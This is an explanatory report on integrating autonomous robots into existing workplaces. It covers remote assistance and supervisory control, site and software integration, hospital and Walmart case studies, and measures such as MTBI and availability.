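# Putting autonomous robots to work in existing workplaces: integration, supervision and recovery from failure

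## What the robots do and what people do for them

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements within a task. Such robots now carry bins through warehouses, lift parcels out of piles, bring supplies to hospital wards and, in small numbers, handle parts in car plants. Professional service robots are those that businesses use outside factory production. Manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's association. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics. Factories have a separate and much larger stock of 5 million industrial robots.

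Many of the newer robots work in buildings designed for people, where they regularly stop until a person fixes a problem, such as a burst box, a pallet left in the aisle, or a shiny wrapper that the camera software can't handle. Anyone who runs or evaluates such a deployment needs to know how much human work a robot requires, what kind of work it is, and what risks it carries. The answer depends a good deal on the type of robot.

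### The main kinds of robot

Mobile carriers, wheeled platforms that move goods and find their own way, are the largest group of newly introduced robots. *CARVS* (2026), a study of how to route fleets of carriers, describes a typical arrangement in online retail. Each carrier uses a laser scanner to work out its position on a map and reports it to a central planner, which sends it along narrow aisles with a plastic tote on board. The planner is part of the fleet software, which assigns tasks to robots, tracks them and connects them to the site's other systems. People still take the goods off the shelves and pack them, because grippers cannot yet handle every size, shape and wrapping reliably. Hospital delivery robots are also carriers, but they travel through corridors and lifts instead of aisles.

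A picking arm stays in one place and moves objects within its reach. Amazon's Robin arms separate parcels from a jumbled pile so that a sorting machine can take them one by one. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that they handled up to 6 million packages a day. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) used the Robin set-up in its test cells. The set-up has a standard six-jointed industrial arm that can lift 35 kg and reach about 1.8 metres, with eight suction cups at the end that the software switches on and off separately.

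A mobile manipulator is a carrier with an arm, so it can drive to a shelf and take something off it. Fewer of these than of plain carriers have left the laboratory. The robot in *ORB* (2025) fetches and restocks supplies for operating rooms. Its developers tested it in a controlled set-up and counted a run as a success only if the robot finished it without human intervention. This strict rule is useful to remember when reading about robots in commercial service.

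Humanoids are mobile manipulators with roughly human proportions, and their makers hope to fit them into workplaces without rebuilding anything. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects the public record of their deployments. Figure AI, an American manufacturer, reports that its robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles. Agility Robotics reports that its Digit robots moved more than 100,000 totes for the logistics contractor GXO. These are company figures, and output totals alone can't establish how much help the robots needed. For the manufacturing deployments, the companies did not disclose how often people had to step in.

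### A stored motion and a chosen one

The older kind of industrial robot works behind a fence. According to the *Technical Manual* of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a programmer takes the arm through its task with a portable control box called a teach pendant, and the arm then repeats what the programmer stored. Clamps and fixtures hold every part in the same position. The arm moves predictably as long as the part and the surroundings stay the same, though OSHA warns that a complex program may contain rare movements that surprise workers.

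A picking arm in a parcel centre cannot repeat a stored motion, because no two piles are alike. On every cycle its software takes a new image, finds the outlines of objects, proposes places to grip and chooses among them. Robin's software chooses using a model that estimates each possible pick's chance of success, which Li and colleagues' employer trained on records of real production. Erik Nieves, chief executive of Plus One Robotics, a Texas company that supplies vision software for such arms, told Duddy (2024) in *Supervised autonomy* that outside manufacturing, a robot has to discover its surroundings on every cycle.

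Whether a robot is fenced off is separate from whether it is autonomous. OSHA's category of collaborative robots covers machines designed for direct contact with workers, and some of those repeat a fixed program, while an arm that chooses every grip may well work inside a cage. Sensing and choice change how robots fail. A fenced welding arm mostly stops because a part is out of place or a component has failed. A picking arm can fail even in perfect mechanical order, because its software made a wrong prediction about an unfamiliar object.

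Developers increasingly replace hand-written rules with learned policies, neural networks that turn camera images into movements after training on many demonstrations. Learned policies cope with more variety, but Lan and colleagues point out that a policy does not by itself decide which task comes next, check that the result is right or recover when it is not. They propose giving those duties to a general-purpose AI model that plans, calls on the robot's skills and verifies the outcome, so that one person could oversee many robots and deal only with unusual cases. As of November 2026, this had largely not been put into practice in workplaces. In every deployment they reviewed where the company disclosed what happens when the robot cannot cope, a person took over.

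### One torn parcel

For example, a picking arm at a parcel centre has to lift parcels one at a time from a pile onto a conveyor belt. A box arrives with its top torn. The software outlines it like any other box and chooses a spot near the middle, so the suction cups land across the tear. Air leaks in, and the grip is too weak to lift the box. The control program allows a second attempt from a slightly different position, which also fails.

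The torn box is an exception, a situation that the robot's normal routine does not cover. More attempts might rip it further, so the program stops the task, draws the arm back and holds it still. A robot has made a safe stop when it has reached, unaided, a state in which it can wait for help without endangering anyone. This is fairly easy to arrange for an arm that is bolted to the floor and holding nothing. It is harder for a carrier that halts in front of a fire exit, or for a humanoid that needs power to stay upright.

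The system now sends a picture of the pile to a supervisor, the person responsible for noticing or responding to a robot's problems, who may be in the building or in another city. *Robots Work, People Rule*, by Plus One Robotics employees Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, describes this step at a working shipping site that used the company's equipment. The company calls a remote supervisor a "crew chief". A request appears on the crew chief's screen with the same image that the robot's software used, the crew chief clicks on the item to pick, and the arm picks it. The robot was back at work within five or six seconds. A later company account, *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*, gives an average of about ten seconds, four for sending the image and six for the person to respond.

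This is remote assistance, in which a distant person gives the robot information or a suggestion and the robot still controls its own movement. If the crew chief had moved the arm with a joystick, it would have been teleoperation, in which a distant person controls the movement directly.

For a small tear the click may be enough, since the crew chief can mark an intact patch of cardboard or send the arm to a different parcel first. It doesn't help when a box's contents are on the floor. In *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots*, Nieves tells Ames about a box that breaks open and leaves DVDs everywhere. The crew chief then has to alert someone on site, usually from the maintenance department. On some sites that person is a robot wrangler, who sets up, watches over, frees and restarts the robots. They walk to the cell, make sure the arm cannot move, gather up the discs,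 take the box away and restart the machine. Before Plus One introduced remote help, every failure its arms could not resolve required a visit like this, and most of the lost time was spent getting to the cell.

The click and the clean-up are both interventions, meaning human actions without which the robot could not continue or would have continued wrongly, but they take very different amounts of time. Suppose an arm needs sixteen interventions in an eight-hour shift. If each takes ten seconds, the arm loses less than three minutes, and its availability, the share of scheduled time in which it is able to work, is 99.4%. If each takes five minutes, it loses an hour and twenty minutes, and availability drops to 83%. The mean time between interventions (MTBI), which is running time divided by the number of interventions, falls only from about 30 minutes to 25.

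Finally, the platform at Suay and colleagues' site stored the image, the request and the crew chief's answer, and the company used them to retrain the software. This mattered because the first version, trained on some 9,000 images, encountered much that its training hadn't covered. About 23,000 of 36,000 pick cycles over 15 weeks triggered a call for human help. The software's accuracy at finding objects, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.95 on the original test images but only 0.58 on images from the site. Retraining on the crew chiefs' answers raised accuracy on the site images to 0.82 and left accuracy on the original images almost unchanged. These results come from one site, and the vendor measured them. Still, the number of exceptions a buyer counts in the first month will probably change, provided that someone keeps the records and uses them.

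### Watching, answering and patrolling

The crew chief waits for requests. Watching a robot continuously is the most expensive way to oversee it. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in public streets, found staff quietly following supposedly unassisted robots along their entire routes, a practice it calls "staged autonomy". Continuous watching makes sense in a trial, when nobody yet knows how the robot will fail. As a permanent arrangement, it ties up one person per robot and so saves little, if any, labour.

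People supervising a robot also have to decide when it is in trouble, and they differ in how soon they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. In each run, everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, which they could do once, by setting a point for the robot to drive to. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, and results from tunnels may not carry over to warehouses. Still, the study suggests a problem with comparing robots by how often people step in, because novices may have sometimes helped a robot that was about to free itself.

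Crew chiefs work by answering robots' requests, which leaves them free between calls. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, the crew chief hears a beep, sees a picture of an empty blue tote and clicks "Empty", and the robot moves to the next tote. The company says one crew chief can look after 20 or more robots this way. The number of robots one person can keep working is called the fan-out, and it is the method's main economic attraction.

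People can help a robot only if someone or something reports the problem. A robot will not request help if its software registers a successful pick while the contents are spilling out of the box. Plus One says its human staff are still the best defence against spilled packages, torn conveyor belts and other unforeseen faults. The company has also tried using an AI system to answer routine requests, testing it against 6,000 earlier human answers. Experienced crew chiefs judged 80% of the system's choices acceptable, whereas people get more than 95% of picks right first time. Its responses took three to seven seconds on average, much like a person's, but some took as long as 22 seconds. Plus One decided not to let the system answer alone and began exploring how to use it to prepare suggestions for the crew chiefs.

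A remote person cannot always resolve a robot's request for help. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which two robots cleared rubbish from a mock home, either alone, with a distant person helping on request, or with that person operating them throughout. In all three conditions, the rules left collisions between the robots to the developers, who restored the machines and put them back at their starting positions.

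The third method is to have people patrol the floor. Ames reports that warehouses call these people "water spiders" because they dart about the building, resetting one robot and picking up a package that another has dropped. Patrollers can spot problems that no robot reports, such as a pallet that will block the aisle in ten minutes. The drawback is that a problem may have to wait until a patroller comes by. Most sites of any size will probably need a mixture, with remote staff for the many quick questions and people on foot for problems that need hands-on work.

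### Supervisory control

Engineers have had a theory of this division of work since the 1960s, when Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleague William Ferrell wanted people on Earth to operate mechanical arms on the Moon. Radio signals take more than two seconds to make the round trip, so an operator who steers the arm directly has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan proposed that the operator instead send goals to a computer on the Moon, which would carry them out with its own sensors and report back. Sheridan later recalled in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the arrangement helped even without a delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

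The name "supervisory control" comes from office life, where a manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the manager gets a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, described the manager's role as a cycle of five steps: plan the work, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the result. In the parcel centre, planning includes deciding which parcels go to the arm, and instructing includes setting the limit of two attempts. The click is an intervention, and retraining on the stored answers is part of learning. Sheridan and Hennessy also described how one supervisor with one computer could serve many machines. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) starts from the same scheme to study how programmers oversee AI systems that write code.

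Sheridan and Hennessy argued in 1984 that a supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system appears, whatever its real reliability. A supervisor who doubts the machine spends extra time checking it, and past some point would rather do the job by hand. A site can therefore end up paying people to watch robots that already call for help when they need it.

The other is a gap, because their supervisor acts through a computer, as in the control room of a power station, while much of the work around a warehouse robot is done by hand, within reach of the machine. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (Porfirio, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 research papers that mention wrangling and found that more of them described physical work than any other kind. Supervisory control explains the crew chief's job rather well, but it explains much less about the work of the person who has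 to reach under a stopped arm for the DVDs.

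## Fitting the robot to the site

The building causes some of the problems that supervisors and wranglers deal with. If a carrier gets stuck at the same fire door every morning, an automatic door opener will help more than a faster supervisor. Integration usually means connecting a robot to a site and changing the site to suit it. The natural order is to find out how people really do the job, adapt the building, connect the software, agree on handovers, and then settle who deals with each kind of exception.

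### Watching the work first

Suppose the official procedure is for a hospital porter to take the lunch trolley straight from the kitchen up to the ward. In practice the lift is always full at half past eleven, so the porter leaves the trolley in an alcove and a colleague collects it ten minutes later. Nobody has written this down, so a robot programmed from the official procedure will wait at the full lift every day and get in people's way.

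Only observation reveals arrangements like this. For *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, researchers watched nursing staff at work in an emergency department, intensive care units and elsewhere, and sorted the obstacles to robots under people, environment, tools and tasks. The same categories would work for a warehouse. A buyer most needs a list of the day's irregularities, with rough counts, as a first draft of the exceptions the robot will face. It would cover which aisles fill up and when, what people do with a box that has no label, and which rule everyone breaks to finish the shift.

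One survey may not be enough, even for a single building. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* summarises an ethnographic study by Mutlu and Forlizzi that followed an autonomous delivery robot on an internal medicine ward and in an obstetrics unit. The two groups of staff differed in how useful they found the robot and how readily they accepted it. Staff on the medical ward, where it interrupted the daily routine, hardly tolerated it.

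The survey should also check that the robot addresses a real problem and that nothing simpler would solve it. In 2020 Walmart withdrew shelf-scanning robots from 500 shops. Axios' *Robots vs. retail workers* reports that it did so because it had found that people could do the job.

### Floors, doors, lifts and wireless coverage

A carrier's laser scanner often sits near the floor and measures distances in one horizontal slice, so it can miss a tabletop or the raised forks of a lift truck. Glass also gives it unreliable readings. Door thresholds and steep ramps stop small wheels. A camera-guided arm that works well in the morning may misjudge boxes when the afternoon sun comes in through the dock doors.

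Wireless coverage needs to be tested on the move, at robot height and with the racks full, because metal and liquids in the stored goods weaken the signal. Coverage matters more when the controlling software runs off site. Corpuz and Bogle (2026) explain in *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* that Agility Robotics uses Amazon's cloud to run the software that manages its humanoids' warehouse tasks. The customer's internet connection is then part of the installation, and a network outage can stop the robots.

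A robot that uses a lift has to call it, detect that it has arrived, check that there is room and keep the door open long enough to drive in. This usually involves the lift company as well as the robot's supplier. The site also has to decide who goes first when people and robots need the same lift. At Danbury Hospital in Connecticut, the service lifts carry signs giving robots priority, which shifts some of the waiting from robots to people.

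Lift capacity can have a large effect on whether deliveries arrive on time. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) ran 33,079 real transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany through a simulated hospital, using assumed staffing levels, deadlines and lift capacity. In one scenario without robots, doubling the lift capacity cut late deliveries from 55% to 3%. Buying robots would have been the wrong way to reduce lateness at that simulated hospital.

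When Siwek and Świetlicka added two robots to their model in a separate experiment, the share of late or unfinished requests rose by 0.37 percentage points, and by 0.82 points for urgent requests. These effects are small and the model rests on many assumptions, but the explanation is believable. The robots queued for the same lifts as everyone else, needed charging and cleaning, and took up the time of the staff they were supposed to relieve.

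### Connecting the software

A warehouse robot's work starts in the warehouse management system, the database that records where stock is kept and which orders are due. Factories have production systems that schedule work at each station, and hospitals have ordering systems for their laboratories and pharmacies.

For example, the warehouse system might issue a task to move tote 4411 from a shelf to packing bench 6. The fleet software chooses a carrier, plans a route and sends it. When the carrier signals that it has arrived, a worker takes the tote and presses a button to confirm. The fleet software passes the confirmation to the warehouse system, which updates its records.

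Each of these messages needs a rule for when things go wrong. Suppose bench 6 is full, so the worker lifts the tote off the robot and puts it on bench 7 without pressing anything. The tote is fine there, but the database still lists it as on the robot, and the robot is waiting for a confirmation that nobody will send. A customer might also cancel the order while the robot is on its way. A supplier's demonstration is unlikely to include a cancelled order, so the buyer should ask to see one.

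VDA 5050 is a widely used message format intended to let one central controller direct vehicles from several manufacturers. If every make of vehicle had its own format, engineers would have to write a new link for each combination of vehicle and fleet software. The German car industry's association, the VDA, developed VDA 5050 with the machinery makers' association, the VDMA.

In version 2 of the standard, from 2022, an order describes a route as a series of points joined by lines, with actions attached, such as picking up a load at the third point. The controller releases only the first part of the route for driving and leaves the rest provisional, so it can hold a vehicle before a busy junction or change the rest of the route. The vehicle sends back its position, battery charge, load, progress and any errors. A "fatal" error means the vehicle cannot run until a person intervenes.

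This covers only the connection between the controller and the vehicle. A site still has to connect the controller to its warehouse system, doors and lifts. The standard doesn't prescribe how the controller should prevent traffic jams. Manufacturers can also add their own actions and error names, so two compliant vehicles may report a blocked path in different terms, which someone then has to reconcile.

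The standard also assumes a single controller. If two suppliers each bring their own controller and their vehicles share an aisle, the vehicles can block each other even when both systems fully comply with the standard. The standard does not cover picking arms. Fatal errors are reported to the controller within moments, but the standard does not specify who should go and deal with them.

### Handovers and exceptions

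Most hospital delivery robots cannot load or unload themselves. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, a follow-up simulation with the same Freiburg requests, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) gave each step of a delivery a plausible duration.

Loading and receiving a laboratory specimen takes 1.8 minutes of staff time whether a person or a robot carries it. The robot adds about two minutes of coordination at the start, two minutes of cleaning at the end and, averaged over all trips, a quarter of a minute for faults. So it saves staff time only if it replaces a carry of more than four minutes, which is about 300 metres on level ground at the model's walking speed. The actual break-even distance is longer, because someone also has to walk to meet the robot at the far end. These durations are assumptions, but any site can measure its own with a stopwatch.

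The timing of a robot's requests for help also matters. Under a dispatch rule designed to minimise lateness, 46% of robot trips in Siwek and Świetlicka's model began when no transport worker was free. A stricter rule, which sent a robot only if idle staff could serve it, halved the calls on staff and also reduced lateness, mostly because it sent fewer robots. Deliveries were still most punctual when people made all of them. However, the model hospital had plenty of transport staff, and the result might differ in a hospital short of them.

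A good handover can be simple. *Odense University Hospital*, an account of a Danish customer by the rob manufacturer Mobile Industrial Robots, describes two robots that set off for the intensive care units at five in the morning. They take the lift, open the doors and text the staff on arrival. The staff load the morning's blood samples, and the robots leave after eight minutes.

The time limit is sensible because staff know how long they have and one busy ward cannot hold up the whole round, but the hospital then needs a plan for samples that miss the robot. The manufacturer reports that the fleet has covered more than 8,000 kilometres in five years without an incident. That is encouraging, though it averages only about 4.4 kilometres a day across the fleet.

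Each item on the survey's list of irregularities needs a role assigned to handle it, and a second role for when the first person is unavailable. If moving a box left in the corridor is up to whoever is nearest, the job tends to go undone or always fall to the same obliging person. Two of the papers in Porfirio and colleagues' review of robot wrangling describe people who had taken on the work without anyone assigning it to them. After fieldwork at three Danish hospitals, Tornbjerg Eriksen concluded in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work* (2023) that hospitals need a clear division of responsibility for the robots and dedicated support staff.

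### A hospital basement in Denmark

*How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) is one of the most detailed accounts of a poor fit. In 2016 a medium-sized Danish hospital installed mobile robots to spare its kitchen staff the effort of moving heavy carts of cutlery through the basement. The robots, which towed the carts, came from the same manufacturer as those in Odense. Four years later the researchers interviewed 26 employees, 16 of them from the kitchen, watched two robots at work and took a tour led by kitchen staff.

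The basement corridors were narrow and busy. They had one lane for pedestrians and cyclists and another for the porters' trucks, and nobody had formally assigned the robots to either. At the junctions, the hospital and the robots' developers had marked out robot lanes. Staff took the markings to mean that the robots would stay in these lanes, but the robots had to leave them to steer around people, trucks and whatever was on the floor, and they often drove down the middle of the corridor.

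As a safety function, a robot stopped when a person or an object came too close, but staff who didn't know this saw only that it kept stopping. They also went on leaving boxes and containers in the corridors, unaware that these stopped the robots. A robot that couldn't get round a box waited until the box was gone, and could stand there until its battery ran low.

The porters gained nothing from the robots and had the most to lose, because the robots held up their trucks in corridors too narrow for overtaking. Some workers switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. The kitchen staff had a tablet that showed where each robot was but not what it was doing, so they couldn't tell sabotage from a technical fault.

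Eight of the 16 kitchen workers had gone back to doing the robots' tasks themselves. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup did not estimate the financial cost of this, and they found interviewees through other interviewees, so the proportion is only a rough indication of how common this was. It is still a poor result after four years, since the robots were meant to spare these workers heavy work. Those who kept using the robots also had to look after them.

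The hospital had not run a pilot, and Tornbjerg and Kanstrup suggest that one might have exposed the problems in time to fix them. A fortnight in one corridor would probably have been enough to reveal the problems with the lanes and the boxes, but the porters' hostility may have taken longer to develop. The hospital could still have predicted it by including the porters in a survey, since they would have said they had nothing to gain from the robots.

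### Walmart's warehouses

Walmart has the same kind of problem on a far larger scale. It employs more than 140,000 warehouse workers and is automating most of its roughly 200 US supply-chain buildings. *For Walmart, Replacing Humans With Robots Is a Multibillion-Dollar Struggle* (Nassauer, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* that October, describes the difficulties.

"Breakpack" is the job of taking single items out of cardboard boxes to send them on separately. People do it without thinking. Walmart and its suppliers looked for robots that could sort goods into bins while moving quickly past workers, but the systems they tested either failed or cost too much. They eventually designed small wheeled robots with motion and obstacle sensors, which are now going into more than a dozen warehouses.

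The cardboard shipping boxes that Walmart had used for years are also too big for the automated systems, the small robots that shuttle goods break down too often, and some products, such as large bags of dog food, don't fit. The executive in charge, Rob Montgomery, told Nassauer that the company was at "peak complexity". Managers said that having to upgrade working buildings without disrupting daily operations made everything harder, according to an agency summary of the report carried by the Israeli news site ynet in *הרובוטים של וולמארט לא מצליחים להרים שק מזון לכלבים* (2026).

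The box problem shows how integration can reach beyond the building. Walmart can buy different machines, repack goods on arrival or get its suppliers to change their boxes. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Walmart Are Turning Retail Efficiency Into Someone Else’s Expense* (2026) notes that suppliers may end up paying for new packaging and infrastructure. If they do, Walmart's accounts of the project will leave out part of the cost.

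Goods that don't fit the automated system need a second route, with its own space and staff. Stroh (2026), in *Walmart to build Ohio fulfillment center for oversized goods*, reports that Walmart is spending $300 million on a separate centre near Cincinnati for large items such as televisions and furniture. Walmart might well have built the centre regardless of automation, but a site that automates only its standard-sized goods must also decide, on a smaller scale, where to handle the rest.

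In *Walmart Running Into Trouble as Its Super-Expensive Robots Can't Handle the Realities*, Tangermann (2026) reports that the *Journal*'s sources at Walmart also said the automated warehouses now spend more on mechanical and electrical engineers than on pay for unskilled workers. Even a successful project should eventually reach this point, because automation is supposed to replace many lower-paid jobs with a few better-paid ones. A more useful comparison is the total cost of handling one box before and after automation.

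Walmart replied that "new technology is never perfect on day one" (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). On 29 October, three weeks after the report, it signed an agreement with its supplier Symbotic committing it to about $6 billion of further automation (EconoTimes, *Walmart Commits About $6 Billion to Expanded Symbotic Automation Agreement*, 2026). The money will pay for systems at 25 regional distribution centres and includes $125 million for developing better ways to pick, rack and move stock. Walmart evidently believes it can solve these problems, or at least that the savings will outweigh them.

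### What integration costs

Itemised bills for robot projects are hard to find, and the best-known estimate is old and concerns factory arms. The International Federation of Robotics put worldwide sales of industrial robots in 2016 at about $13 billion, and estimated that the market was about three times as large with software, surrounding equipment and engineering included. By that estimate, the robot is about a third of a project's cost, so halving its price would cut the total by only about a sixth. Integration work itself accounts for less than the remaining two thirds, because some of that money goes on hardware such as grippers and fences.

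The ratio may be quite different for carriers, which need no fence and no fixtures to hold parts in place. It also depends on fleet size, because much of the cost is fixed for each site. Connecting fleet software to a lift, for example, takes about as much work for two robots as for twenty. A two-robot trial will therefore look expensive per robot, or misleadingly cheap if the supplier lends its engineers for free.

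Building work can be a large expense too. Gonsalves (2026) reports in *Walmart plans $8M phase of Texas distribution center remodel* that one phase of the renovation, which includes new electrical and goods-handling equipment, costs $8 million. Tangermann reports a much larger sum for the grocery chain Kroger, which wrote off $2.6 billion after its network of automated fulfilment centres failed to pay off, but that figure reflects the failure of a whole business plan and isn't a measure of integration costs.

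Robots also take up staff time, which doesn't appear on an invoice. In Siwek and Świetlicka's experiment with two robots, helping the robots took 56 minutes of staff time a day for every 100 beds. Meanwhile, the time that transport workers spent idle in stretches of ten minutes or more, a cut-off the researchers chose for the comparison, fell by 11.5 minutes a day for every 100 beds. A business case based on the number of robot trips multiplied by the minutes a porter used to need for each would have shown a saving.

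### Would better AI make this easier?

People in the industry sometimes claim that integration is as hard a problem as the AI. The best argument for this is that much of the integration work has to be repeated at each site. An improvement to the software that chooses grips can reach every customer in the next update, but an engineer who gets a robot to work with the lifts in one hospital may have to start again at the next, because its lifts are different. Sites also keep changing, and a new rack layout or style of packaging can undo last year's work. Chains with many similar buildings avoid some of this repetition, which may be one reason Walmart is willing to persist through its early difficulties.

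Capable robots can also fail to help. The robots in Siwek and Świetlicka's second simulation developed a fault on only 2% of trips, but the hospital was still more punctual without them. Eliminating the faults would save a quarter of a minute of staff time per trip, while coordination and cleaning take four minutes.

The main argument for humanoid robots is that a more general robot needs fewer changes to the site. If a robot can open an ordinary door and take a box off an ordinary shelf, nobody has to motorise the door or replace the shelf. Garg (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* that humanoids let manufacturers modernise existing factories without costly changes to the infrastructure, though Garg was writing for Siemens, which sells software for such projects.

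After its trial of Figure's humanoids in the United States, the BMW Group reported that the move from laboratory to production was faster than expected, and that movements trained in the laboratory carried over quickly to stable shifts. But BMW had chosen the body shop for the trial because it was already highly automated. Self-driving carriers brought nearly all the material to the line, the staff were used to new machines, and the company already had standard interfaces for connecting the robot. It also had to involve its IT, safety, process and logistics departments early on. The trial is good evidence that a humanoid can be put to work quickly at a well-prepared site, but much weaker evidence that the same is true at an unprepared one.

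BMW's next project, in Leipzig, suggests how long the process takes even for an experienced buyer. The robot first had to pass an assessment on paper and laboratory tests using real BMW tasks. A first test in the plant followed in December 2025, and the company planned a second from April 2026 to complete the integration before the pilot began that summer. This humanoid moves on wheels, so the floors will affect it much as they do any carrier.

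Better AI would remove some of the work. It should cope with afternoon sun and unfamiliar boxes, and with breakpack, which is mainly a problem of seeing and handling. A robot that understood its surroundings better could ask a passer-by to move a box instead of waiting beside it until the robot's battery ran down. AI that writes software could also make linking systems much cheaper, including the tedious job of matching one manufacturer's error names to another's.

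Better software would do little about physical limits. Oversized boxes and bags of dog food need different machines or different packaging. A shuttle that breaks down because a part has worn out needs a better part. A robot that shares a narrow corridor with patients has to drive slowly. Good scheduling can get more out of two lifts, but only up to their capacity.

It also would not settle who moves the box, who answers for a late blood sample, whether robots or patients go first at the lift, or what the porters get in return for putting up with the robots. People have to agree on these matters among themselves. None of this requires a scientific discovery, so as a research problem integration is easier than the AI. For a buyer, the claim that integration is harder is closer to the truth, because these negotiations and building works take months at each site and will make up a growing share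 of the effort as the robots improve.

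## Measuring how often the robot needs help

Even a robot that suits its building will sometimes need a person's help. Site managers need to know how often before they can plan staffing or hold the supplier to a promise. Suppliers tend to quote a success rate, but that doesn't by itself show how much help a robot needs, since a fleet with a 99% success rate can still keep someone busy all day.

### Four measures

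An attempt is one go at a piece of work, such as a single pick or delivery. Four ratios cover most of what a buyer needs to know:

- Success rate per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- Tasks per hour = completed tasks ÷ hours
- MTBI = running time ÷ number of interventions
- Availability = running time ÷ (running time + stopped time)

Stopped time is scheduled time when the robot cannot work, for example because it is charging or waiting for help. Running time is the rest of the scheduled time.

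If interventions cause all the stops, availability equals MTBI ÷ (MTBI + average length of a stop). Longer stops reduce availability, as they did for the picking arm in the parcel centre. The robot may spend much of a stop waiting for someone to become free, so availability depends on the site's staffing as well as on the robot, and MTBI is a better guide to the robot itself.

A buyer needs several of these numbers together. A slow carrier may almost never get stuck and still deliver too little, and a fast robot arm can produce a lot because someone stands next to it clearing jams.

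### How small error rates add up

Many jobs have a long series of steps, and one failed step can spoil the whole job. Suppose a job has 50 steps and a robot gets each step right 98% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 steps succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To complete 99% of such jobs, the robot would have to get 99.98% of its steps right.

A robot can recover from some failed steps without a person's help. If each attempt works 98% of the time, and the robot detects every failure and tries once more, it completes 99.96% of the steps and 98% of the jobs. Real robots gain less from retrying, because whatever caused the first failure, such as a torn box, is usually still there. Even so, a robot that can detect and correct its own failures may save more human work than one that is slightly more accurate.

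Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025), in *From Pixels to Shelf*, measured one robot at several of these levels. They programmed a $25,000 mobile manipulator to restock shelves and tested it in a mock supermarket. In each of 70 tasks, the robot had to move about ten cans or small boxes from a cart to a shelf, for a total of 724 objects. It handled 98.3% of the objects correctly but completed only 87% of the tasks without a mistake. If failures had been independent, it would have completed about 84% without a mistake. The actual rate was probably a little higher because several failures sometimes occurred in the same task, which the researchers attributed to a slow network.

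Eight of the nine tasks that went wrong were partial failures, in which the robot carried on but left some items missing or out of place. The other needed a person, after the robot completely lost track of the printed markers it steers by. At the reported average of 68 seconds per item, 724 items take about 14 hours, and a person had to intervene only once in that time.

That is a very good MTBI, but the test conditions were easy. The set-up imitated a closed shop at night, with no customers and even lighting. The cart already stood near the shelf, and the robot left three-centimetre gaps between items, where shops leave about three millimetres. People also do the job about ten times faster. In a real shop, someone would have to fix the eight half-finished shelves in the morning, and the MTBI would not include that work.

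### Thirty robots at 99%

Suppose a warehouse has 30 robots, each making 60 attempts an hour. In 99% of attempts, the robot either succeeds at once or recovers by itself. The other 1% need help, which gives 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 interventions per robot-hour (one robot running for one hour). The mean time between interventions (MTBI) is therefore 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 minutes.

Someone looking after a single robot would find this tolerable, since the robot would need help about five times in an eight-hour shift. But the whole fleet needs help 18 times an hour, or once every three minutes and twenty seconds, which adds up to 144 interventions over the shift.

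For a robot that makes 1,800 attempts an hour, raising the share completed without help from 98% to 99% halves the number of interventions, from 36 an hour to 18. At 99.9% there would be fewer than two an hour. Robots are easier to compare by the share of attempts that need help, in this case 2%, 1% and 0.1%, because that share is proportional to the number of interventions.

MTBI also depends on the pace of work. If new software lets each robot make 90 attempts an hour and 99% still need no help, the MTBI falls to 67 minutes, even though the robots are no less reliable per attempt.

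### An hour without a fresh start

Researchers usually test a robot in separate trials and tidy the scene before each one. *Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) argues that this hides problems that build up when a robot repeats its work, such as objects gradually shifting into awkward positions. The company instead tested its robot software in continuous one-hour runs and recorded tasks per hour and mean time between interventions (MTBI).

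In the physical test, a humanoid took an object from each of two bins and dropped both into an open box moving past on a conveyor belt. The company counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time for a cycle or the operator had to stop it. The robot completed 124 tasks in the hour, with a success rate of 82.7% and a mean time between interventions (MTBI) of 137 seconds. At about 26 interventions an hour, this robot would need a person beside it almost all the time.

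It was still much better than the alternatives. π0.5, a publicly available model that the company trained for the task in the standard way, completed 19 tasks an hour with an MTBI of 46 seconds. The same model reached 79 tasks an hour and an MTBI of 95 seconds when trained on the company's own data, which included long recordings of people steering the robot through the task repeatedly without a break. Much of the improvement therefore came from the training data, and robots may get better at long runs once more developers collect data of this kind. An hour is a short test, so the figures could easily change in a second run.

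The company also tried training the robot to move faster. In simulation, this raised output from 251 to 573 tasks an hour but cut the MTBI from 72 seconds to 39. Interventions per hundred completed tasks fell from about 20 to 16, so the faster robot needed less help per task but more per hour. Buyers should ask for both figures, because a manager who pays by the item would prefer the faster version, but the supervisor on duty would get nearly twice as many calls.

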